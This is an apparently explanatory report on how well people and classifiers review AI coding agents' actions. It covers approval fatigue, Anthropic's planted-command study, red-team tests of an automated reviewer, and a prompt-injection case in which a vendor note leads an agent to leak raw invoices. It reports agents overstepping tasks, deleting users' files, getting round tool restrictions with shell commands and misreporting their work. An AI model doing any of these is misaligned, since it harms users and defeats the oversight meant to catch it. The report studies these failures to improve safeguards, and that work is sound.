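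The effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

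These numbers don't transfer directly to approval prompts, because reading a command is different from searching a picture. But in both tasks, the correct answer is nearly always that nothing is wrong.

### False threats in real X-ray images

Many airports use a similar remedy during routine screening. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener soon learns that the threat was false, and the system records how many such images each screener catches. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

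Screeners do well on these images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a detection rate of 88 percent at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80 and 90 percent. The gap between these rates and 3 catches in 70 probably has several causes. Threat image projection tests only whether someone can read an X-ray image, while the American auditors could also get past a body scanner or a careless pat-down. Screeners also see the false images often enough to expect them.

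Some planted threat images also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images and estimated from the ratings that 34 percent of planted threat images contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 percent for threats added to a bag. A screener who learns to recognize the fakes will score higher on the tests without getting better at finding bombs.

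It is less clear whether planted images also help people find real threats. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among many Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of the real trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised detection in the real trials without increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the added trials, and detection improved little for a letter that never appeared in them.

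Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports using threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. They add that performance data on the system are restricted, which makes its settings hard to study. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

Mitchell and colleagues propose showing reviewers an occasional planted error. If the results with letters carry over, planting fake deletions would help programmers notice deletions but might not help with a stolen password.

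### One dangerous prompt per session

In 2026 Anthropic used a planted threat to compare manual review with auto mode. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The displayed command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

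The testers stopped the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 percent). Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers who saw the dangerous prompt early in a session stopped the command about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the people who reached 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers to begin with, part of the drop reflects their existing habits rather than fatigue. In its article, Anthropic doesn't report the size of the two groups or how it chose when to make the swap.

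The study can also help answer whether an approval is evidence that a command is safe. Anthropic gives no approval rate for the study's ordinary prompts. If the testers approved 97 percent of them, the rate Anthropic reports for everyday use, then their approval lowered the odds that a command was dangerous by only about 11 percent.

Paid testers had no files of their own to lose, and people may read more carefully when the project is theirs. But the task should have been easier in other ways, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was meant to be clearly dangerous. The study can't show the net effect of these influences, so 13.6 percent is not an estimate of what programmers do on their own projects.

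Anthropic was also evaluating a change it wanted to make, so it could have unintentionally favored commands that its own classifier handles well. Its article doesn't list the commands. But even if the classifier had caught only half as many, it would still have stopped more than three times as many as the testers did.

More seriously, the study doesn't report how often the classifier wrongly blocked safe commands in the same sessions, so it measures only half of the reviewer's job. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, although auto mode clearly doesn't do that in normal use. Anthropic reports that only about 10 percent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

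### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic published a head-to-head comparison that shows how often testers and the classifier disagreed about the same command, which their separate detection rates don't show. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
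| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers detected 13.6 percent of the 1,053 commands, but having a person review every command in addition to the classifier would have stopped only 6 more than the classifier alone. The total would have risen from 937 to 943, and the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Adding the classifier to manual review would have stopped another 800.

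The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If the two reviewers had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have stopped about 13.6 percent, or roughly 16. Apparently the commands that the classifier missed were harder for people to catch as well. A second reviewer is most useful when it catches what the first misses, but here the two tended to miss the same commands.

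In daily use, people who review commands after a classifier might do even worse. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If the classifier removes 89 percent of the dangerous ones, about one in 9,000 of the commands left for a person to review will be dangerous. Because of the prevalence effect, people would probably miss a larger share of threats this rare.

Manual review adds more protection when there is no classifier or other safeguard, since all 143 of its catches would then count. It would still miss six out of seven dangerous commands. Because 110 commands got past both manual review and the classifier, a user who has both still needs backups or a sandbox.

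The table has little bearing on Wang and colleagues' argument that users know things a model doesn't. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands in a project the testers didn't own, so the testers had no private knowledge to use. A test of the argument would need planted commands that only the project's owner could recognize as mistakes. In such a test, the owner might add far more than 6 catches in 1,053.

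### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

Players of "Continue? Y/N", a 2026 browser game, did much better than Anthropic's testers. The player approves or refuses a coding agent's commands against the clock. According to the post that introduced the game, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, players get a fatigue rating in one minute.

The game's author later published results from about 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The average player stopped 66.3 percent of the threats and missed 33.7 percent. Coincidentally, about 34 percent of the commands that players saw were threats, a figure that reflects the game's design rather than the players' performance.

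Some players got high scores on threats by refusing almost everything. About 35 percent caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while refusing no more than one safe command in five. Players refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes old build files, 45 percent of the time, and a command that points the project to a company's internal package source 59 percent of the time. An agent whose user refused this much routine work would be nearly useless. At the other extreme, 7 percent of players approved every prompt.

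Players missed 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, but 35 percent of commands that reached outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7 percent approved. Like `python3 setup.py`, it runs a script whose contents don't appear in the command. Players missed the game's three commands of this type 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

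These results support the idea that a prompt protects better against a visible deletion than against data theft by a script with an ordinary name. They also cast doubt on whether more information would fix the problem, since most players approved the analysis script even though the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that it sent data to an outside address.

Some of the misses reflect disagreement about what counts as a threat. Just under half of the players approved a command that displays the user's shell settings file. The command exposes any passwords kept in that file but is otherwise harmless. The author accepts that several prompts were ambiguous because they lacked context.

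Players stopped about five times the share of threats that Anthropic's testers did. The prevalence effect predicts such a gap, since threats made up a third of the game but appeared only once per session in the study. But the players also chose to play and knew they were hunting for threats, while time pressure probably lowered their scores, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from prevalence. The author acknowledges that real threats are much rarer than those in the game, so the game's detection rate is probably too high to apply to ordinary work.

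Players also missed more threats near the end of a run. The author suggests that they may have been rushing to answer a few more prompts before the clock ran out. Fatigue could produce the same pattern, but a run lasts only about a minute.

### Outside tests of automated review

Automated review should face the same scrutiny, including tests by people who are trying to defeat it. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12 percent of the attacks. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo tested the classifier again, it missed 7 percent.

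The 7 percent figure covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it may make the classifier look slightly better than it is. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. This suggests that Anthropic improved the classifier generally and didn't just patch the examples it was given.

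Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. The real rate could still be higher, since an agent that oversteps while trying to help may be harder to catch than an attack, because its action resembles the work the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) cites Anthropic's earlier figure for real actions of this kind, of which auto mode missed 17 percent. The tests used different material, so the figures can't show whether the classifier improved between them.

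In a second outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, the company Trajectory Labs examined hidden instructions, the threat people are least equipped to notice. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But those models also resisted nearly all the attacks with permission checks turned off, when the average success rate was 0.09 percent. The test therefore provides almost no evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

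The same test is more informative about OpenAI's automated reviewer. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 percent of the time when Codex had full access to the machine, and 5.8 percent of the time with automatic review turned on. Review and its sandbox together therefore prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the vendors', so the test left out some of the vendors' safeguards. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

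Like the players who approved `npm run analyze`, auto mode's classifier may also lack information about what a script will do. *Shall We Approve?* proposes a system called Caper that first runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the environment. A reviewer then compares the actual effects with the task, and if it blocks the command, Caper undoes the changes and sends the agent the reason. In tests against six existing systems, Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes on both benchmarks.

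## Approval rates and reports from everyday use

Tests with planted threats give a detection rate, but only for people in a test. Software vendors' logs of ordinary use record real decisions by people with their own files and passwords at stake. But nobody has marked which requests in these logs were dangerous, so they usually give an approval rate without a detection rate. Operating systems and browsers produced such logs long before AI agents existed, and some are much better evidence than others of how well prompts protect users.

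### Windows Vista

Before Windows Vista, most home users worked from an administrator account, so any program they started could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control gave programs ordinary privileges by default. When a program needed more, Windows asked the user for approval on a protected screen that malware could not imitate.

In *User Account Control* (October 2008), Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi reported that consumers with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original Vista and 91 percent after its first service pack. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were "responding out of habit", and added that many would call this entirely predictable.

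The approval rate rose slightly even as the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50 to 33 percent. The logs fit two explanations. People may have kept approving out of habit, or the remaining prompts may have been mostly for software they wanted to install.

But Vista's prompts also led software makers to stop demanding administrator privileges they didn't need, a benefit that click records wouldn't show. Largely as a result, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. A program without those privileges can do less damage if an attacker takes it over, whether or not anyone read the prompts. Agent prompts may be having a similar effect, since vendors have built sandboxes and classifiers partly to get rid of the prompts.

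Fathi's data came from customers who had agreed to send it to Microsoft. Some expert users had turned the prompts off, so they had no approvals to count.

According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 prompts users by default when a program tries to change the computer, but not when they change Windows settings themselves. Microsoft also tested clearer dialogs, and 83 percent of participants could explain why they were seeing one.

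### Android permissions

Early Android phones listed everything an app wanted to access on a single screen before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others as they installed apps. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allow, and 42 percent of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed.

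Felt and colleagues recruited survey respondents through Android in-app advertisements that offered a free music download. Nearly 32,000 people reached the survey page, many probably by accident, and 350 finished. The laboratory participants answered a Craigslist advertisement in the San Francisco Bay Area and received $60. Neither group is a random sample, but their biases probably differ, so the 17 percent found in both is fairly persuasive.

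Comparing the two groups also suggests that people overstate their own caution. Most survey respondents said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where an interviewer could ask for details, 20 percent of participants could describe doing so.

In 2015 Android 6.0 moved permission requests to the moment when an app wants to use a feature such as the camera, and let users refuse one permission while keeping the app. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues found that their 157 participants still accepted 84 percent of requests over six weeks.

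A larger study suggests that many of those approvals involved some thought. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries and regions made on their own phones. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected, even after controlling for other influences. About 29 percent of those who described themselves as privacy-sensitive denied few requests. They tended to predict more accurately what apps would ask for, so they may have approved many requests because they understood them.

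People denied 15.4 percent of requests that came without an explanation from the app and 7.1 percent of requests that came with one. Explanations could help people recognize reasonable requests, or they could make people less careful. Earlier research that Cao and colleagues cite found that a significant share of apps' explanations were incorrect.

The study probably undercounts refusals. Some apps show their own dialog first, and if the user declines there, the official Android prompt never appears. The participants had also agreed to let a research app monitor their phones for a month in return for $10, which very private people might not do.

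### Browser warnings

The most useful of these records come from browser warnings, because the right response to some warnings is known. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome between late April and early July 2013 and measured how often users clicked through, dismissing the warning and continuing to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
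|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so the click-through rate for them is close to the rate at which users made the wrong choice. Users heeded these warnings 77 to 93 percent of the time, which is strong evidence against the view that people ignore every security message.

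Earlier laboratory studies had mostly reported worse results. In one, more than 40 percent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The test setting may also have influenced Anthropic's paid testers, who stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

The SSL rates are harder to interpret. An attacker on the network can trigger this warning, but so can a harmless website setup error, and the logs don't show which occurred. Chrome's 70.2 percent clickthrough rate could mean that users were reckless or that most of its warnings were false alarms. Some results suggest fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error 81.8 percent of the time, in about half of those cases within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, which were less common, they clicked through 57.4 percent of the time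 and took about a second longer.

Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often they repeat a warning. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, this user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome, the same user sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90 percent.

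In one study of browser warnings, Linux users, who tend to be technically skilled, clicked through 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing that would explain the difference. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and the researchers didn't measure skill directly. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that programmers will be more careful than other people.

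The counts cover only users who agreed to share data, about 1 percent of Firefox users. Firefox's SSL figure is the least reliable of the six because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions of the browser.

Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, adding a bright blue button that led back to safety and hiding the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reported that users heeded 62 percent of the warnings after the new version's release in Chrome 37, up from 37 percent. Felt and her colleagues had also wanted people to understand the threat, but they reported that they failed to achieve this. The redesign therefore got many more people to turn back without knowing why, including some who were only trying to reach a badly configured site.

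Google has also come to use warnings sparingly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, October 2025) announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without encryption. Few public sites still lack encryption, and Chrome doesn't repeatedly warn people about sites they visit regularly. In a trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week, whereas a single coding task can bring dozens of prompts.

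### Claude Code's approval rate

Critics of Claude Code's prompts cite a 93 percent approval rate from an account Anthropic published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent and said a rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively". Neither account gives the number of users, the period or the counting method, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful.

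Either figure is limited evidence of how carefully people review prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of prompts, while someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100 percent. Their approval rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Actual users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000. At most one of those refusals can have stopped the dangerous command, so at least 29 blocked safe ones. Users could have a 97 percent approval rate whether they caught every dangerous command or none.

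A general rule follows, because people can't stop more dangerous commands than they refuse commands in total:

detection rate ≤ refusal rate ÷ share of prompts that are dangerous

A refusal rate of 3 percent proves that users are approving dangerous commands only if more than 3 percent of prompts are dangerous. If one prompt in 20 were dangerous, users could have stopped at most three of every five dangerous commands, and must have approved the rest. Close to 100 percent of browser malware warnings involve a real danger, so their click-through rate is a good measure of how often users ignore one.

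A reviewer can approve almost every action and still stop most of the dangerous ones, as the classifier in auto mode shows. When Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. In a separate set of 52 real actions in which agents overstepped, it missed 17 percent. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and these rates held, the classifier would block about 48 of every 10,000 actions, including about eight dangerous ones, and approve 99.5 percent. That approval rate is higher than that of the people it replaced, even though the classifier would stop about five in six dangerous actions. The comparison is rough, because the employees' actions may be a different mix from those that prompt ordinary users.

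Approval rates of 93 or 97 percent don't prove that users are rubber-stamping prompts, though the critics who cite them may be right that it happens. Better evidence would be how long people take over each prompt, as Google recorded for Chrome's SSL warnings, or how often users later undo something they approved. Anthropic's two accounts include neither measure.

### Why users reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. They are evidently willing to reject an agent's proposals, so laziness or blind trust can't fully explain why they approve 97 percent of permission requests. Plans appear less often than permission prompts, and at a point when changing direction still takes little effort.

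People can reject a plan for many reasons that have little to do with danger. A programmer may prefer a different library, want smaller steps or realize that the original request was unclear. If 39 percent of plans were dangerous, hardly anyone would use the product. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how many of the rejected ones would have caused harm.

Preference and danger sometimes overlap. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes cases in which agents deleted files they had been asked to archive or rename. A user who read "delete the old files" in a plan could have stopped that mistake. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because it didn't escape the character and the shell reads an unescaped `~` as the home directory. A plan would have described that step as removing one stray file.

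### Users who no longer see the prompts

The approval rate covers only prompts that appear, and many users have reduced the number they see. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which it considers practically the same thing. It doesn't say whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

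Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

These choices distort the approval rate much as Firefox's remembered exceptions distorted its click-through rate. Suppose a programmer sees 100 prompts and refuses three, so her approval rate is 97 percent. If she had approved the 60 most routine commands in advance, she would have seen 40 prompts and refused the same three, and her rate would have been 92.5 percent. She would look more careful with no change in her protection. Sessions with no prompts don't affect the rate.

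The allow-rules are better evidence for the critics than the approval rate is, because even an attentive user can't review a command that runs without a prompt. An employer who cites manual approval as a safeguard would be wrong about many of these users' commands. The danger depends on where the agent runs, which Anthropic's figures don't show. Auto mode partly addresses the problem by suspending very broad rules while it is on, so the classifier still checks the commands they would have allowed.

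### Reports of damaged files

Public complaints describe cases in which something went wrong, which the approval rate doesn't measure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 agent products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

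Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without a demonstrated effect. Of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome, 40 percent caused a loss that could not be fully recovered.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information. Six reports fall into both groups.

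Both sides of the theater dispute can use the 80 reports. Defenders of prompts can point out that no one reviewed the action, so the cases show what happens without prompts. The study attributes the problem to the prompts, since it found that users turned them off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection because it got in the way of having the agent clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project, which a prompt might have prevented.

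The 31 uninformative prompts damage the defenders' case more, because in those cases the check was working as designed. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can edit.

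Reports like these can't show how often prompts work. People write to GitHub when an agent deletes their files, but seldom when they read a prompt, reject it and carry on. The reports also leave out losses that went unnoticed, apart from a few that security researchers found. Nobody can calculate a risk without knowing how many sessions went well. Automatic approval appears in 28 percent of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with checks off. The similarity between these figures doesn't show that turning off prompts makes no difference, because they cover different products, periods and kinds of event.

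### What programmers say they do

In October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, reported what software practitioners say about their own decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several statements:

| Statement about permission requests | Share of 107 |
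|---|---|
| I read them carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

If these answers are accurate, only a minority of users approve everything without looking, and most save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place. The Android study found the same pattern in actual behavior. This is a reasonable way to catch a visible deletion, but not a harmful script that looks routine.

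The answers probably make people look more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of respondents have become less careful. In Felt and colleagues' study of Android users, survey respondents also claimed more caution than other users could support with details in an interview. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, and people with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to take part. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The survey also didn't record which agent each person used, so researchers can't link the answers to any vendor's logs.

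The interviews better explain why people stop reading. One participant worried about permissions at first but noticed that the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Some paid less attention because their agent was confined to a sandbox, which may be sensible rather than a sign of fatigue. An approval log would record the same click for all of them, so Salerno and colleagues warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference when designing systems that learn what to allow.

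Refusals can be ambiguous as well. One participant refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the participant believed it had found a way around the refusals. It might have found a method the participant would have accepted, but the participant had no way to tell. The concern is realistic, since 77 of the 290 file reports involved shell commands that bypassed the rules on an agent's built-in tools. In some of them, an agent that was not allowed to read a file with one tool displayed it with `cat`.

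## Experiments that change the prompt or train the person

Some users may approve dangerous actions because the prompt leaves out information they need. If people catch far more of them with a better prompt, the low detection rates in earlier tests are evidence against particular prompt designs rather than against human approval itself. Researchers have tested this by giving different people different prompts. Employers have run much larger experiments on the related idea that training makes people more careful.

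### A harmless request that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the request shows that sending this file would break the user's rule.

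Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative if a person can see it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Reading the prompt more carefully helps with local violations but not with cumulative ones.

They propose a prompt called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account, and tracks which source each file came from. The prompt shows the user's original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The ledger doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

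### Four prompts compared

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's restriction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth was the ledger, which organized the same facts as the third around the consequence. Each volunteer ruled on 12 requests, six of them unsafe, in a session of about 20 minutes, for a total of 960 decisions.

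| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

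The detection rate rose from 45 percent with the short description to 76 percent with the ledger. Approval also became better evidence of safety, lowering the odds that a request was unsafe by 72 percent with the ledger, compared with 40 percent with the short description.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The evidence that organizing those facts helped is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may have made no difference to unsafe approvals or increased them slightly. They report no interval for the 22.5-point drop between the short description and the log, but it is nearly twice the margin of error for the comparison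 between the ledger and the log, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

The study may overstate how badly the short prompt works in practice. The prompt didn't display the user's restriction, and the volunteers reviewed scenarios someone else had written. A user who had typed "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it.

The better prompts also had drawbacks. Compared with the short description, the ledger doubled the median time per decision, raised the number of safe requests refused from 10 to 17, and felt considerably more demanding. These drawbacks matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, users would refuse about 190 more safe requests and spend roughly 15 more hours deciding for each additional unsafe request the ledger stopped. That might be acceptable for a company's payments, but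 hardly for every shell command.

The ledger didn't help with the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the ledger or the log. These numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

### Using the same facts to block actions automatically

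A monitor that can show a reviewer where a file came from can also compare that history with the user's restriction and block the action automatically. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open-weight language models acting as agents. Without the automatic gate, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs that contained an attack. With it, they did so in 6 and 7. The gate slightly reduced the ordinary work completed, by four of 120 harmless runs for each agent.

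In a separate test, the monitor flagged 89 percent of violations (107 of 120) and wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe actions (5 of 120). People using the ledger caught 76 percent of violations and refused 14 percent of safe requests. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that once software has assembled the relevant facts, a person may not be the best judge of whether an action breaks a clearly stated rule.

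The gate depends on the user stating the rule. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the monitor caught 30 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and raised three times as many false alarms. This partly supports Wang and colleagues' argument that no model can recover information nobody gave it. But a user can provide that information once, at the start, without approving every later action.

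The gate also needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The agent completed only 77 percent of its harmless runs because the gate blocked anything it couldn't assess. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person with a statement of what is missing. People would then see fewer requests, but those might be the hardest ones.

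### Faster review and misplaced confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, although the cart contained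 only two of them.

The second study compared three ways to summarize an agent's finished work. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers who approve an agent's plan make the same mistake.

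In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that added the checklist to the agent's full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the added confidence only just excludes it.

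How the checklist was made may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this problem by recording actions directly, but its monitor can also make mistakes. Hossain and colleagues say a further study should show people incorrect summaries and measure whether they notice.

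Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how people review finished answers, not how they approve actions. Their participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a benefit of the new display, since people in a hurry wouldn't normally repeat the agent's work.

### Checks that miss the fault

People can also check an agent's work and still miss its problems. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, but others realized only later that they had been careless. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly".

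They then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

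In 65 of these 71 misses, participants did some checking beyond the required test. But in 23 cases they made only a general check, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, a billing program ignored refunds. Testing it with a canceled charge didn't reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

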